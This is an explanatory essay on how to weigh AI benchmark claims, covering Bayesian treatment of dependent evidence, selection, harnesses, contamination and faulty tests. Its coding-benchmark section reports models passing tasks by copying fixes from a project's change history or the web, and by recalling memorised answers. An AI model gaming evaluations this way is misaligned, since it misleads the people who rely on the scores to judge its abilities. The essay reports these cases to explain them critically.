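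Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood ratios of independent reports rather than counting the reports. Eight reports with a ratio of 6 each have a combined ratio of about 1.7 million, enough to outweigh prior odds of a million to one against a claim. Deming also interprets Hume as counting observations, so that after a million stones have fallen, it would take a million and one reports of a floating stone to make the claim credible. The mathematician Charles Babbage argued against Hume in 1837 that if witnesses are independent and tell the truth more often than not, the agreement of enough of them will always outweigh the improbability of any given miracle.

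### Five reports and a common flaw

Babbage's argument suggests that a doubter who resists one report should soon be persuaded by several. Suppose the bookkeeping developer announces good scores on five benchmarks, and each report has a likelihood ratio of 6. If the reports are independent, the ratios multiply.

combined ratio = 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 7,776

posterior odds = 7,776 / 19 ≈ 409

The credence rises from 5% to 99.8%. Independence here means that if we already know whether the model has the ability, the result of one test doesn't help us predict the others. The scores are still related, since a capable model should do well on all five tests.

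Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends part of Hume's position, argues that witnesses probably never meet this condition, even if they do not collude. AI benchmarks often don't meet it either. For example, all five bookkeeping benchmarks may have drawn on the same published textbook exercises, which the model saw in training. A common flaw is a fault, like this one, that would inflate many results at once.

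Suppose that if the model lacks the ability, there is a 10% chance that the tests share a flaw that lets it pass each one with a probability of 0.9, the same as a capable model. Otherwise, it passes each test with a probability of 1 in 15. The false-alarm rate for a single report is then the same as before.

0.10 × 0.9 + 0.90 × 1/15 = 0.09 + 0.06 = 0.15

Five reports give a very different result. A model with the ability passes all five tests with a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 0.590. A model without it can pass all five either because of the flaw or by chance on each test separately.

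through the flaw: 0.10 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.0590

by accident: 0.90 × (1/15)⁵ ≈ 0.000001

combined ratio = 0.590 / 0.059 ≈ 10

Odds of 10 to 19 are a credence of 34%. The table shows how the credence changes as the reports come in.

| Favourable reports | Credence if false alarms are independent | Credence if a common flaw is possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 65% | 33% |
| 3 | 92% | 34% |
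| 4 | 99% | 34% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 34% |

The first report has a ratio of 6 in both columns. If a common flaw is possible, the second report has a ratio of only about 1.6, given the first, and the third has a ratio of about 1.05, given the first two. Ahmed concedes that Babbage's conclusion can survive without independence if the ratios do not approach 1 too quickly. In this example they approach 1 so quickly that further reports of the same kind would never take the combined ratio above 10, which is 1 divided by the chance of the flaw. If that chance were 1%, the limit would be a ratio of 100 and a credence of 84%.

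The five reports are still useful because they practically rule out a series of accidents, leaving the possibilities that the model has the ability (34%) or that the flaw exists (66%). The reader now needs a test that distinguishes between these two. It could use a company's unpublished accounts, which a model could not have memorised from textbooks. If a model without the ability has a 1 in 15 chance of passing, whether or not the flaw exists, a pass has a ratio of 0.9 × 15, or 13.5.

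posterior odds = (10 / 19) × 13.5 ≈ 7.1

The credence rises to 88%. Replacing one of the original five tests with this one, instead of adding it as a sixth, would have given practically the same credence. The same reasoning applies to the long table of scores published with a new model. If one developer ran all the tests in the same way, the fortieth row may add almost nothing to a reader's belief that the scores are genuine, even if it shows something new about the range of tasks.

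A milder form of dependence arises when the reader does not know the false-alarm rate. Suppose it is either 0.05 or 0.25 for all five tests, with equal probability. The average is 0.15, so one report still has a ratio of 6. But five successes are much more likely to occur by accident if the rate is 0.25, which lowers their combined ratio from 7,776 to about 1,200. That still gives a credence of 98%. Doubt about the exact error rate matters far less here than even a modest chance of a flaw that makes the tests worthless.

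### When agreement is too good to be true

In the table, extra reports that share a flaw are useless but harmless. But such reports can also lower a reasonable person's credence. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) show this in *Too good to be true* with a Roman pot that was made in either Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for a trace element is positive for 70% of British pots and 30% of Italian ones. However, one pot in 100 comes from a workshop that added the element to its clay, and these pots test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made.

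The two origins are equally likely at the start. The probability that the pot is British peaks at about 95% after five positive tests out of five. Further positive tests lower it, because even a British pot should sometimes test negative, so an unbroken run of positives makes the unusual workshop increasingly likely. With enough positive tests, the probability returns to 50%.

The same thing can happen with eyewitnesses. Gunn and colleagues took error rates from experiments in which people tried to pick out the perpetrator of a staged crime from a line-up, and added a small chance that the police had arranged the line-up so that nearly everyone would choose the suspect. Starting from even odds of guilt, if that chance is 1%, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. If it is one in 10,000, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. They relate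 this to a rule of ancient Jewish law, under which a court acquitted a defendant if all its judges voted to condemn him.

The bookkeeping example follows the same pattern if the common flaw makes a model pass every time instead of nine times in ten. Credence in the ability then peaks at 29% after two reports, falls to 24% after five and is back to 6% after 20. It falls because a capable model would probably have failed at least one of 20 tests, while a model that had memorised the answers would have passed them all. A single failure can therefore strengthen the case for the ability. Four passes and one failure would rule out the flaw and raise the credence to more than 99%.

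That last result depends heavily on the assumption that a model that benefits from the flaw never fails. If such a model passed 99% of the time, the credence after four passes and one failure would be 78%. Few readers of an AI announcement could tell a 99% pass rate from a 100% one, so it would be unwise to treat an occasional bad score as proof of honesty.

The limit on what repeated tests can show also assumes that the flaw makes them completely uninformative. Gunn and colleagues note that if the test still distinguishes slightly between British and Italian pots from the unusual workshop, the probability falls at first but eventually rises towards certainty. Similarly, if the flaw let the bookkeeping model pass only 60% of the time, compared with 90% for a capable model, five passes would bring the credence to 80%. A long run of results can therefore outweigh a flaw that inflates scores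 somewhat, but not one that lets an incapable model pass as often as a capable one.

### How many results a set of benchmarks is worth

A common flaw that either exists or does not is one way to describe dependence. Another is to measure how strongly the errors of different benchmarks are correlated. Suppose that n benchmarks measure the same ability, that their errors all have the same variance s², and that the errors of any two have correlation r. The variance of the average score is then

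(s² / n) × (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The average of m independent benchmarks would have a variance of s²/m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the number of independent benchmarks that would be just as informative.

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If 20 benchmarks have a correlation (r) of 0.3 with each other, they count as about 3 independent benchmarks, because 20/(1 + 19 × 0.3) is about 3. Adding more benchmarks of the same kind hardly helps, because 100 would count as about 3.3 and the effective number can never exceed 1/r.

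People discussing AI progress on online forums have made the same point informally, arguing that 20 benchmarks with the same trend could amount to something like three data points, because most benchmarks are not very independent and the same pressures influence which ones people build. For example, developers may favour tasks that separate the current leading models. The argument comes with no calculation, but the formula gives about three if the errors have a correlation of 0.3.

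Nobody knows whether they do, and the published correlations between benchmarks can't settle it. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed scores on 12 benchmarks for 96 configurations, where a configuration is one model at one effort setting. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, and the average correlation was 0.79. Putting 0.79 into the formula would make the 12 benchmarks count as only about 1.2 independent ones.

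Using 0.79 in the formula would be a mistake, because it is a correlation between scores and the formula requires a correlation between errors. Five accurate bathroom scales will rank people almost identically because the people differ in weight, not because the scales share a fault. Benchmark scores may likewise be correlated because some models are better than others. To separate this from a shared error, researchers would need to know the models' true abilities, which they can't observe directly.

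Zhu's analysis illustrates how hard it is to separate real progress from better test preparation. A single factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks had in common, and release dates explained about half of the differences between configurations on this factor. When Zhu removed the part of each score that a model's release date could predict, the factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points. Zhu points out that the removed part includes real progress, since later models have better data and training methods. But developers may also have become better over time at preparing models for tests, and release dates don't show how much each contributed.

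The correlations between scores are more useful for judging how many different abilities a set of benchmarks covers. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes the idea that every benchmark measures its own separate ability as the "naive assumption of many leaderboards". Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, measure the departure from it with a statistic they call effective dimensionality. They first break the differences between models down into uncorrelated components. If component i accounts for a share λᵢ of the variation, then

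effective dimensionality = 1 / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Two equally important components give a value of 2. If one accounts for 90% of the variation and the other for 10%, the value is about 1.2. The six benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of 4,576 models, had a value of 1.7. Two of the six, BBH and MMLU-Pro, ranked models very similarly, with a correlation of 0.96. A test of function calling, in which a model uses external software, lists 20 categories but has a value of 1.5.

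Other audits have found a similar pattern in narrower fields. According to *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), one component accounts for 95.25% of the variation in the scores of ten models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The overlap varies more in tests for robots and other physical systems. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) found some benchmarks that ranked models almost identically and others, such as BLINK, that ranked them quite differently.

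These figures depend on which models the researchers compare. Across all 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a mathematics benchmark and a reasoning benchmark had a correlation of about +0.5. Sha and Zhao found a correlation of −0.64 within a selected group of 188 models. Large models tend to beat small ones at everything, which hides differences that appear among models of similar strength. Smaller components can also be useful even when one component dominates. When Zhu predicted a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on the other 11, the statistical methods that worked best did slightly better with three factors than with one.

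If the claim is that a new model is good at many different things, good scores on 20 overlapping benchmarks are much weaker evidence than good scores on 20 unrelated ones. Overlap matters less for a narrow claim, provided that the benchmarks do not share a flaw. Five tests of bookkeeping should give similar results, and their agreement is a reason to trust them if different people wrote the problems and ran the tests.

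### Whether varied evidence confirms more

The benefit of a test without the common flaw is an instance of what philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier state that, other things being equal, more diverse evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. They distinguish two kinds of diversity. Evidence can come from sources that would go wrong for different reasons, such as two laboratories with different harnesses. It can also concern different aspects of the hypothesis, such as whether a bookkeeping model can reconcile bank statements and whether it can prepare tax returns.

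In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann (2002) found exceptions to the thesis that more varied evidence gives stronger support. In their model, two positive results from the same instrument can be better evidence than one positive result from each of two instruments. Each instrument is either completely reliable or a randomiser, which gives a positive result with a fixed probability whatever the truth is, and the user does not know which kind it is.

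Suppose an instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable and is otherwise a randomiser, which gives a positive result 20% of the time whether or not the hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis is true, the probability of two positives from the instrument is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2², or 0.232. If it is false, only a randomiser can give a positive result, so the probability is 0.8 × 0.2², or 0.032. The likelihood ratio is 7.25.

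With two separate instruments, the probability of two positives is (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2)², or about 0.130, if the hypothesis is true, and (0.8 × 0.2)², or about 0.026, if it is false. The ratio is only about 5.1. A randomiser that rarely gives a positive result is unlikely to give two in a row, so the second positive from the same instrument makes it more likely that the instrument works. For the simple case in which both results concern the same fact, Bovens and Hartmann's condition for one instrument to be better is

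2 × (1 − probability of being reliable) × (1 − randomiser's rate of positives) > 1

If the instrument in this example had a 60% chance of being reliable, two instruments would be better than one. One instrument can also be better than two when the results concern different consequences of the hypothesis, but the condition for this is more complicated.

Bovens and Hartmann's third exception is about what to test with a single instrument. In their model, a second positive result about the same consequence always raises confidence in the hypothesis, but a second positive about a different consequence can lower it. This happens when the instrument is probably unreliable, an unreliable one nearly always gives positives, and the consequences would be uncommon even if the hypothesis were true. A comparable case would be an AI evaluator who seems to pass every system on every task. When the bookkeeping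 model passes a second, very different test from this evaluator, the reader may learn more about the evaluator's standards than about the model.

These results depend on how an unreliable instrument behaves. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, replaced the randomiser with a biased instrument that always errs in the same direction. In the numerical example, a second positive from the same instrument adds nothing, because a biased instrument that gave one positive is certain to give another. The ratio for two positives from one instrument falls from 7.25 to 2.25, while the ratio for two instruments stays at about 5.1, so positives from two instruments are now the stronger evidence.

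Claveau and Grenier later found exceptions in this model too, some of which arise even when the sources are probably reliable. Suppose one evaluator is 90% likely to be reliable and otherwise equally likely to pass everything or fail everything. An AI model with some general ability has a 20% chance of passing each of several very hard tests, and a model without it has a 5% chance. Two passes on the same test, which a reliable evaluator would always score the same way, are about 2.4 times as likely if the model has the ability. Two passes on different tests are only about 1.6 times as likely. Even a model with the ability would rarely pass both, so two passes are more likely to come from an evaluator who passes everything than from a reliable one. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

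For AI benchmarks, the rule of thumb is probably better than these exceptions suggest. Contamination and generous harnesses tend to push scores in one direction, as in Claveau's model, so a second laboratory's test, with its own problems and harness, will usually add more than a rerun of the original. A small benchmark with an erratic grader is more like Bovens and Hartmann's randomiser, and rerunning it may be better. Most real tests fall between the two. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) objects that in both models an unreliable instrument gives completely irrelevant information, whereas even a contaminated benchmark may separate a good AI system from a very bad one.

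## How a reported score can mislead

The bookkeeping example used an invented false-alarm rate of 15%, because nobody has measured the real rate for AI announcements. A reader can still estimate the rate for a particular claim by asking how a system without the claimed ability could have got the same score. The system may have been lucky, or its developer may have published only the best of many attempts. Part of the score may have come from the harness, the answers may have leaked into the training data, or the test may be faulty. Some of these problems can also lower scores, so finding one doesn't prove that a system is worse than its developer claims.

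### Chance

A benchmark is a sample of the problems its makers could have set. The standard error is the typical distance between a model's score on that sample and the proportion of all such problems the model would solve.

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a model solves half of all problems, its score on a benchmark of 100 problems has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so a score anywhere between 40% and 60% would be unremarkable. Halving the error takes four times as many problems, and reducing it to 1 point takes 2,500 problems.

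Many well-known benchmarks are small. GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark whose scores developers often quote, has 198 questions. At a score of 77%, the standard error is about 3 points, and for the difference between two separate scores it is about 4. The research institute Epoch AI tested gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, on this benchmark with different prompts and settings and got average scores from 74% to 80%. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that these differences were not statistically significant, and that scores varied about as much when the settings stayed the same. A lead of 3 points on GPQA Diamond is therefore very weak evidence that one model is better than another.

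Comparisons between two models are more precise if both answer the same questions and the developer publishes the individual answers. Suppose that out of 200 questions, model A solves 12 that B fails, and B solves 4 that A fails. A then leads by 4 percentage points. Only the 16 questions on which the models differ affect the lead, so its standard error is about √16/200, or 2 points, compared with roughly 4 if the two scores are treated as independent. Readers usually can't do this calculation because launch tables give only totals.

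Sometimes readers can't even check whether a difference between two scores could be luck, because the number of test items isn't published. TNW reports that the two Stanford researchers who criticised OpenAI's changing figures for GPT-6 Astra also looked up the internal test behind its hallucination rate, and found that the documentation did not give the number of items. The difference between the two published rates, 4.2% and 2%, could easily be luck if the test had 200 items, but almost certainly not if it had 2,000.

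Repeating a test reduces the effect of chance in any single run, but the score still depends on which problems the benchmark happens to contain. Only testing on more problems, or different ones, can reduce that second source of chance.

### Selection

Luck inflates a reported score more when a developer makes several attempts and reports only the best. Suppose ten versions of a model each have a true success rate of 50%, and each is tested on a different set of 100 problems. The highest of the ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard errors, or about 7.7 points, above the true rate, so publishing it alone is misleading even though every score is genuine. If the ten versions face the same problems and tend to solve the same ones, their scores differ less and the exaggeration is smaller. Testing the winning version again on new problems reveals the exaggeration, because its new score will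 on average be about 50%.

In the best-known case of selection, the versions differed in quality. LMArena is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, LMArena ranked a version submitted by Meta as the best open model, according to Huang and Palazzolo in *Llama 4’s Rocky Debut*. That version ranked second among all models. LMArena later ranked the version that the public could download 32nd. The votes for the first version may have been honest, but they did not measure the model that the public could download.

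Meta denied at the time that it had trained its models on test sets. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, said as he was leaving the company that the team had used different models for different tests to improve the scores. He called the results "fudged a little bit", as quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. These statements are compatible, because a company can choose a different version for each test without training any of them on the answers. LeCun was leaving to found a start-up and had reasons to distance himself from Llama 4, but the two LMArena rankings independently support his account. LMArena exposed the problem simply by testing the released model.

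Developers also choose which benchmarks to show. Two equally good models will each lead on about half of 20 benchmarks, so each developer could publish a truthful table in which its own model wins every row. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were highlighted by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in the announcement of only one model. Even the most popular, a mathematics competition called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

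Developers described the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench was designed to test coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a coding test. Others listed it under reasoning or under skills for autonomous agents, and the same company sometimes changed the label from one model to the next. A reader checking whether a company's models have become better at reasoning could end up comparing a coding score with a science score.

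These figures show that the choice of benchmarks varies widely, but not that developers hid bad results. Baack and colleagues recorded what companies highlighted, and nobody outside the companies knows what they left out. A specialised model may need a specialised benchmark, and many of the benchmarks were less than a year old, so other developers had had little time to adopt them. To detect selection in a particular announcement, a reader can check whether it omits any tests that the same developer reported last time.

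A score can also mislead when it is compared with an outdated rival's. When Anthropic announced Claude 3 Opus in 2024, it compared the model with scores for GPT-4 from March 2023, although OpenAI had since released better versions. Chan points out in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* that the newer GPT-4 Turbo beat Claude on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had scores. He also thinks that Claude 3 was slightly better to use than any GPT-4 model of the time, so the conclusion may have been right even though the comparison was unfair.

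### The harness

A harness can change a score far more than chance does. OpenAI and ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, 7.8% and 38.3%, and two for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

Comparing Sol's two scores overstates the effect of the harness, because they come from different games. The 7.8% is its official score on ARC Prize's leaderboard, while OpenAI got the 38.3% on the public games, which anyone can play online. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on those public games, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Changing the harness therefore raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the rest of the gap comes from the choice of games. For the same reason, the 38.3% does not show that Sol had overtaken Claude Opus 5, whose official score was 30.2%.

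Astra's two scores come from the same games. ARC Prize published the results for every level of reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
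| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Each headline figure is the highest of six scores. Picking the highest hardly matters in the Provider Adapter, where every score is above 96%. In the Standard harness, the effort setting makes a large difference, and more reasoning doesn't always raise the score. Astra did twice as well there with no reasoning as with a little. The Provider Adapter run also cost less at every effort level.

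OpenAI has a good explanation for the gap. It examined Sol's failures and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and summarise long histories, and its products work that way. On this view, the official harness tested Sol under a handicap that it never has in normal use. OpenAI's two settings also cut Sol's text output to about a sixth.

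ARC Prize defends its Standard harness because it gives every model the same minimal interface, with all the information needed to solve a game. It believes a future AGI should be able to solve games under these conditions. If each company brings its own settings, the scores partly measure the companies' software. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize co-founder Chollet accepted that this creates "a potential parity issue" but thought it tolerable if everyone reports the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

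The two scores are evidence for different claims, so neither side is wrong. The 99.9% is the relevant figure for whether a customer can buy a system that masters such games. Judging whether Astra is much better than earlier models requires a common harness, on which Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%.

Results with other harnesses make the 99.9% weaker evidence of a leap between models. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that the older Claude Opus 5 completed every level with the Strands harness. Strands Agents has a software kit for AI agents to promote, but TNW mentions a similar result from a harness built by Nvidia. If a good harness can raise Opus 5's score from about 30% to nearly 100%, a nearly perfect score for Astra in a good harness can't show how much better Astra is.

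Smaller differences of this kind are routine. In 2024, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o had scored 88.7% on MMLU, a collection of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions. OpenAI let GPT-4o reason step by step before answering, but compared it with models that had not done so. Chan notes that GPT-4o scored 87.2% when tested with the same method as the others.

Epoch AI has measured how much the harness, which it calls a scaffold, affects scores on coding tasks, where it gives a model tools for reading and editing files. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, by up to 15. Epoch warns that adapting the harness to each model risks tuning it to the test, while a standard harness can underestimate what the best products achieve.

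The company that runs the model can matter even more. Many firms host the same open models on their own servers, and evaluators send their questions to one of them. In Epoch's tests, the model GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond with some hosts and below 40% with others, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Some hosts cut answers short, returned empty ones or refused requests because of heavy traffic. Epoch counted these technical errors as wrong answers to compare the hosts, but for its published scores it normally repeats the run until the errors are gone. Readers should therefore expect a smaller error than this gap in a careful evaluation.

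Hosting faults nearly always lower a score. They are most common just after a release, because hosts need time to set up a new model properly. A disappointing independent result in the first week may therefore reflect the host more than the model. A doubter who treats it as a refutation makes the same mistake as an enthusiast who trusts a score from a generous harness. An evaluator can check for hosting faults by first trying to reproduce a known score with the same host.

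### Contamination and faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of coding ability until OpenAI withdrew its support in February 2026. It consists of 500 problems from open-source software projects. The model receives a description of a bug and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. The model succeeds if its code passes hidden tests, which the project's programmers wrote to check their own solution.

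OpenAI compiled SWE-bench Verified in 2024 from a larger collection, after three experts had reviewed each problem. When progress slowed at around 80%, OpenAI examined whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the problems themselves. According to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), it took the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six software engineers review each. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the hidden tests required details that the description did not mention, such as a particular name for a function. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not ask for.

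These faults lower scores, because a model can repair the software correctly and still fail. The 59.4% applies only to the 138 difficult problems, which makes about 82 faulty ones, or 16% of the full set. If all of those were impossible and the rest were sound, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best model at the time scored 80.9%, so faulty problems may account for most of its failures.

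OpenAI audited the problems that a model often failed, so the audit was well suited to finding tests that reject correct answers. It would have missed most tests that accept wrong answers, since a model tends to pass those. The audit therefore can't show whether faults across the whole benchmark lowered scores more than they raised them.

Contamination had the opposite effect and inflated the score. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the engineers considered almost impossible. One required a setting called "edit_only", which the description never mentioned, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the setting from the software's release notes. Such problems can therefore help detect contamination, because a model that solves one probably had information it should not have had.

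OpenAI then used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. All three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the description for some problems, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's ID number. This proves the models had seen some of the material, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points this added to their scores, if any, since a model may remember a problem it could have solved anyway.

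OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later retracted the recommendation. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks (27.4%) to be broken. In a separate review, software engineers judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. Most of the faults again made tasks unfairly hard, but some tests checked too little and let incomplete repairs pass. This was the main fault in 4.1% of tasks according to the agents, and in 9.4% according to the engineers.

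The record of 80.3% is hard to reconcile with these numbers. If the tasks with unfair tests or misleading descriptions had been impossible, no model could have scored much above 75%. Models must have passed a few dozen tasks that the reviewers thought unfair. They may have guessed what the programmers wanted, or remembered it. The reviewers may also have been too strict. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, which describes an independent audit of the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks lower, at 15% to 24%.

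Some models could find the answers in the test environment. Software projects keep a history of every change, and if an evaluator leaves the later changes in place, a model can look up the fix. The Decoder reports that IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench this way and attracted much attention before a developer noticed. The testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

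The coding company Cursor measured how much looking up answers raised a model's score. In its check, which Hyrax (2026) summarises, 63% of the successful repairs by Claude Opus 4.8 came from the project's history or the web. When Cursor closed off the history and restricted web access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If the model could have solved those tasks only by looking up the answer, the score would have fallen by about 55 points instead of 14. So in roughly three quarters of those cases, the model copied an answer that it could also have produced without looking it up, although it may have remembered some of those answers from training. Whether such runs count as successes also affects measurements of time horizons, the length of task that a model can complete.

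The Center for AI Safety reports in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it tests all models on this benchmark with the same setup. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but it does not solve any of these problems, and every model is still tested on the same broken tasks.

Benchmarks outside coding also contain wrong answers. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse found that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Baack and colleagues note that more than 60% of the mentions of this benchmark in the announcements they studied came after that review. Near the top of the scale, such errors can make a benchmark reward contamination more than knowledge, because a model loses points for correct answers and gains them for repeating memorised official ones.

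### Interested parties

Developers run most of the tests in their own launch tables, and sometimes they also pay for the benchmark. The best-known example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of them. It then emerged that OpenAI had financed the benchmark. Epoch AI explains in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems from it, and admits that it had not communicated this clearly enough.

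OpenAI had access to many of the benchmark's problems and solutions before it announced o3. It had verbally agreed not to train models on them, and Epoch kept a separate set of problems to itself, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The private set was the better safeguard, because outsiders can't verify a promise about training data but can compare a model's scores on problems its developer has and has not seen.

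Epoch published its own test of the released o3 in April 2025. The model scored about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had claimed (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*). Chance can't explain this roughly 15-point gap. Epoch used 290 problems and said OpenAI might have used an earlier set of 180. With those numbers, the standard error of the difference is under 4 points.

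The gap doesn't show that OpenAI had trained o3 on the answers either, since the earlier set may have been easier. ARC Prize, which had tested o3 before its release, said that every version on sale was smaller than the one it had tested. An OpenAI employee said that the company had optimised the released model for speed and everyday use, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. As with Llama 4, the announced score came from a different model from the one customers got. The 25% may well have been accurate, but customers could learn little from it about the product.

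Disclosure has since improved. By April 2026, Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) stated beside the scores that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had exclusive access to part of it.

An interested party can bias the record without falsifying anything, because it has much less reason to look for faults in a score that pleases it. OpenAI investigated the ARC-AGI-3 harness because it was puzzled by Sol's low score, and audited SWE-bench Verified when progress stalled. Both investigations found real faults, but when companies choose what to check this way, even honest corrections will tend to raise their scores.

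A developer's interests can also favour a low score, particularly when the ability is dangerous. Chan describes a test of whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological weapon. OpenAI divided the task into five parts and found some improvement in most of them. It reported no significant effect, but it had applied a statistical correction meant for unrelated questions, which made significance much harder to reach. Chan argues that the parts belonged to a single task and that the combined effect was significant. Anyone who discounts every claim a developer makes about its own product should therefore also discount its reassurances.

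### A new index and a lower rank

In October 2026, Moonshot AI's new model Kimi K3.1 Pro entered the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in fourth place. The following week it was ninth, although the model had not changed and nobody had withdrawn its old score. Pearl (2026) explains in *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* that Artificial Analysis had replaced version 4 of the index with version 5, which contains different tests. Artificial Analysis keeps the questions or the answers private for 60% of the new version.

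Contamination would produce this pattern, because if Moonshot had prepared its model with published test questions, the model would do well on a public test and worse on a private one. Artificial Analysis seems to have kept material private to prevent such preparation. Its estimate of the gap between the best open and closed models also rose from 3 points back to 12, counting Kimi K3.1 Pro as open because Moonshot planned to release it.

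But a new mix of subjects could have the same effect. The physicist Stephen Hsu suggested that American models are stronger in mathematics and science, which the Chinese laboratories he had spoken to had not prioritized. If version 5 gives these subjects more weight, a model that is weaker in them would fall even if its earlier score was earned honestly. A model's rank also depends on how other models score, so a small revision to the test can reorder models with nearly equal scores.

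The fall is therefore only moderate evidence of contamination. A better test would compare public and private questions matched for subject and difficulty. If Kimi K3.1 Pro did much worse on the private ones and its competitors did not, Hsu's explanation would not account for the gap.

### Which checks help most

A check can lower the false-alarm rate only by the amount that the problem it targets contributes. Suppose the 15% in the bookkeeping example consists of 1 point from chance, 3 from selection, 4 from a generous harness and 7 from contamination or faulty tests (these figures are also invented). Repeating the test until chance plays no part would lower the rate to 14% and raise the reader's credence after a good report from 24% to 25%. Using fresh, unpublished and carefully reviewed problems instead would lower the rate to 8% and raise the credence to 37%. Suppose an outside laboratory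 also tested the version on sale, with settings it had fixed in advance. If these precautions together caught nine in ten of the false alarms not due to chance, the rate would fall to 2.4% and the credence would rise to 66%.

The documented cases suggest that chance is usually the smallest of these problems. It shifts scores by a few points on a typical benchmark. Some harness effects are no larger, but others reach tens of points, and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 14 points when it could no longer easily look up the answers. Using fresh problems is usually the most useful single precaution for tests based on public material, such as SWE-bench. It matters less for ARC-AGI-3, because the official scores come from games that ARC Prize does not publish. The main uncertainty there is the harness. However, outsiders can't check private problems for mistakes. The engineers who found the faults in the coding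 tests had to read both the task descriptions and the hidden tests.

Testing the released model takes little effort by comparison, and it would have exposed both the Llama 4 and the o3 discrepancies on the first day. Any reader can check whether an announcement names the exact version, the harness and the number of attempts. If it doesn't, the report's likelihood ratio can't be large, however high the score.

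The number of scandals is an unreliable measure of the false-alarm rate, because the errors people find after publication are not a random sample of results. Investigators look hardest at famous models and surprising scores, and they can only find faults in tests they can rerun or inspect. Llama 4 drew scrutiny because users were disappointed with it. Hundreds of unremarkable scores in launch tables have never been rechecked, and some are probably wrong.

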